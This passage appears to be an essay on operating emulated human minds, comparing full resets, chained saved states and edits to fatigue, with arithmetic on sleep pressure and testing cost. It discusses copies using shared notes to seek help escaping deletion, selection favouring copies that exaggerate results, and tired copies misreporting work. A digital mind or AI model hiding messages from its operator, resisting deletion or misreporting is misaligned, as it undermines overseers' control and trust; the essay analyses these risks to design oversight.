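A full reset restores a brain more completely than sleep does. Belenky's volunteers were still responding slowly after three full nights of recovery, whereas a reset returns every part of the emulation to its earlier condition at once. It would reverse anxiety, hallucinations and the beginnings of mania as easily as slow reactions, along with any gradual changes that scientists haven't yet identified. It also doesn't require understanding how sleep works. Even an emulation whose simulated sleep did nothing useful could keep working through resets, as long as its first saved state was good.

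Resetting also lets an operator know a great deal about the mind that starts each shift. A test of someone's character gradually goes out of date because people change a little every day. With a saved state, which doesn't change, an operator could spend subjective years testing copies and then use it thousands of times. For an emulation whose whole purpose is to be trustworthy, this knowledge could be worth more than the computing that resetting saves.

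For some work, losing memories in a reset is an advantage. Shulman describes teams of emulated inspectors that enforce a treaty between rival countries. Each country could let the inspectors see its secrets, because the inspectors would regularly return to a state from before they saw those secrets. Hanson expects spurs to do confidential auditing and counselling for similar reasons.

*The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) proposes using resets to think better as well as to avoid tiredness. People find it hard to explore an idea properly while they doubt its assumptions. An operator could assure some copies that an assumption is true and others that it is false, then compare their conclusions. The operator could also run trials with the same person in both the experimental and control groups. The trials seem more promising than the assurances, because a copy that remembered agreeing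 to be given assurances in this way would have good reason to doubt them.

### One mistake, many copies

Copies of one saved state share its blind spots. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous faults. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently and the majority decides, they miss 2.8%. Three identical copies that read the same material in the same order could all make the same mistakes. They would then still miss 10%, and their agreement would make the operator overconfident. Reviewers copied from different people would help much more than extra copies of the same person.

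Identical copies don't learn from their mistakes either. A human surgeon who chooses the wrong technique may see the patient again, discover the mistake, and do better next time. A copy deleted after the operation never finds out, and the next copy makes the same choice. To correct the error, whoever runs the copies has to notice it, teach a copy about it, let that copy sleep, and save the result as the new starting state.

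Hanson makes a broader version of this objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman. He argues that relying on brief copies of one central emulation could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge, and the version that does best on average may do each task much worse than a specialist would. The operator could keep a separate saved state for each specialism, but each specialist would first have to be trained, and would need sleep during that training.

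An operator searching for an emulation's peak state could pick a hypomanic one and copy it into every job. The best-scoring state may also have scored well by luck. The operator should retest several candidates on new tasks and prefer a state from an ordinary good morning to one that seems remarkable.

### Notes in place of memory

Before each reset, an emulation on a long project could write down what it has learned. The closest human experiments come from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking. Ought's *Progress Update* (2018) describes Relay, a web app in which each person works on a problem for a strictly limited time, such as ten minutes, and leaves information in a shared workspace for the next person.

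*Solving Math Problems by Relay* reports that groups found it hard to solve mathematics problems this way. The difficulty may have come from the problems, the teams or the software, so the result is weak evidence about whether the method can work. Ought also had people judge single steps of an argument with very little context. These judges could detect some invalid arguments by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed, even about arguments with only one to five steps.

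Copies of one person should do better than strangers, since they share the same habits and shorthand, and each could work for hours instead of minutes. But the notes would keep growing. If each four-hour copy adds notes that take six minutes to read, the 41st copy will spend its whole run reading, and the project will have had 82 hours of useful work by then. Summaries would postpone this but lose detail that somebody may later need. It is also hard to convey in notes a skill, or the feeling that one approach is more promising than another.

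Resetting a tired emulation doesn't remove the errors in its notes, so every later copy would start from them. The operator should label each note with how long its writer had been awake and have a fresh copy check the important notes.

The notes could also carry messages that the operator would not want. Shulman points out that a copy that cares about its own survival would rather escape than be deleted, and it might use the notes to ask later copies for help. Hanson expects most emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember rather than as death. Shulman mentions a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer leaned the other way. But that copy, made at the moment of destruction, would keep all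 the person's memories, while a deleted worker's last few hours would be lost. Letting copies retire at a very slow speed would take little computing power and give them less reason to resist.

### How short runs add up to a long day

If notes aren't enough, the operator can save each copy at the end of its run and start the next one from there. Shulman suggests something like this for longer jobs, where the operator saves new states after the emulation has learned what it needs. This works well if the remaining tasks can be done in parallel. An emulation saved two hours after waking could study for four hours, and the operator could then run a hundred copies for an hour each without any of them being awake for more than seven hours.

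The trouble begins when each stretch of work builds on what the emulation learned in the one before. If the first copy starts two hours after waking and every copy works for four hours, then after n copies the emulation has been awake for

2 + 4n

hours. The table adds the sleep pressure that the two-process model predicts, on the same scale as before, where a normal bedtime is 0.62.

| Copy | Length of its run | Time awake at the end | Sleep pressure at the end |
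|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 hours | 6 hours | 0.35 |
| 3rd | 4 hours | 14 hours | 0.58 |
| 4th | 4 hours | 18 hours | 0.66 |
| 6th | 4 hours | 26 hours | 0.78 |
| 10th | 4 hours | 42 hours | 0.91 |

The tenth copy would remember one unbroken stretch of work and, if the emulation were faithful, would feel like somebody who had missed a night's sleep. An operator who looked only at the length of each run would see ten short shifts. Nobody outside would notice a long day passing, because at k = 1,000 the ten runs take 144 seconds of outside time.

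### Three ways to restart

Suppose we could describe an emulation's state by what it has learned (m) and how fatigued it is (f). It starts work at (m₀, f₀) and finishes at (m₁, f₁). A full reset returns it to (m₀, f₀). Sleep produces a new pair, in which fatigue is low again and the brain has processed the day's learning. An engineer who edited only the fatigue variables would create (m₁, f₀), a state living brains don't normally reach, in which fatigue is low but the day's learning is still unprocessed.

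| Method | What the emulation keeps | What it loses | What could go wrong unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | The rested brain and tested character | Everything learned since the save | Repeated mistakes, false notes, a badly chosen starting state |
| Chain of saved states, with real sleep | Most of what it learned | Working time, and the guarantee of a fixed character | Short or ineffective sleep, gradual changes in values |
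| Editing only fatigue | Everything learned, at first | The warning that it needs sleep | Declining memory and learning, side effects of the edit |

A chain that includes periods of real sleep is safe for the same reason that ordinary life is. The emulation could work for four stretches of four hours after waking, then sleep for eight hours before the operator saved it again. This takes 1.5 hours of computing per hour worked, the same as never resetting. Running the emulation faster while it sleeps would shorten the wait in the outside world, but Hanson expects an emulation's cost to be roughly proportional to its speed, so the sleep would need about the same total computing.

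The operator could recover most of the saving by letting only one copy in ten sleep. Ten copies would work separately for 16 hours, then the operator would keep one, let it sleep for eight hours, and delete the rest. That takes 168 hours of computing for 160 hours of work. Shulman proposes a similar method for education, in which the copies that learn best become the starting point for the next generation. However, what the nine deleted copies learned would survive only in notes. An operator who always kept the copy that reported the best results would tend to keep copies that exaggerated.

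Editing the fatigue variables looks like the most attractive option because it would keep the day's learning without sleep, but fatigue and memory don't separate as neatly as m and f. Resetting the chemical tags on synaptic proteins might erase part of that learning, while keeping the tags might leave the emulation tired. Even an edit that removed the tiredness and kept all the learning would only hide the need for sleep.

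Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues argue that fatigue and boredom during demanding work reflect the value of other things the mind could be doing, rather than some resource running out. If they are right, editing out that kind of fatigue wouldn't push a brain beyond its limits, but it could still make the emulation persist for days with an approach that a bored person would sensibly have dropped. The theory concerns the tiredness of concentrating on a task, which people can feel after a good night's sleep, so it gives no reason to think that sleep is dispensable.

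Shulman expects most software changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill. *Book Review* treats these side effects as a minor concern because the operator can restore a damaged mind from a backup. This is an advantage over human medicine, but the operator has to notice the damage first, and restoring the backup discards the learning the edit was meant to preserve.

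### Checks before each restart

Each copy must inherit the run log's count of waking hours, and only real sleep, not an edit, may reset it to zero. The ten-link chain would then be immediately obvious from the count.

The operator can run behavioural tests on a spare copy and compare its results with those of a rested copy. The working copy then isn't tired by the tests and gets no practice at them. The tests should cover learning as well as reaction time.

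Rare faults take many trials to find. Suppose a tired emulation would misreport its work in one case out of 20. The operator would need to test 59 varied cases for a 95% chance of catching this at least once, and repeating the same case on identical copies would reveal almost nothing new. If each case takes ten subjective minutes, the full test needs nearly ten subjective hours of computing.

Testing a single rested state adds little computing per use, because the operator will use that state thousands of times. A chain of edited states requires far more testing, since each link produces a new, untested state. With four hours of work and ten of testing per link, each hour of work would take about 3.5 hours of computing. Testing only every fourth link would reduce this to about 1.6 hours, still more than the 1.5 hours needed if the emulation sleeps.
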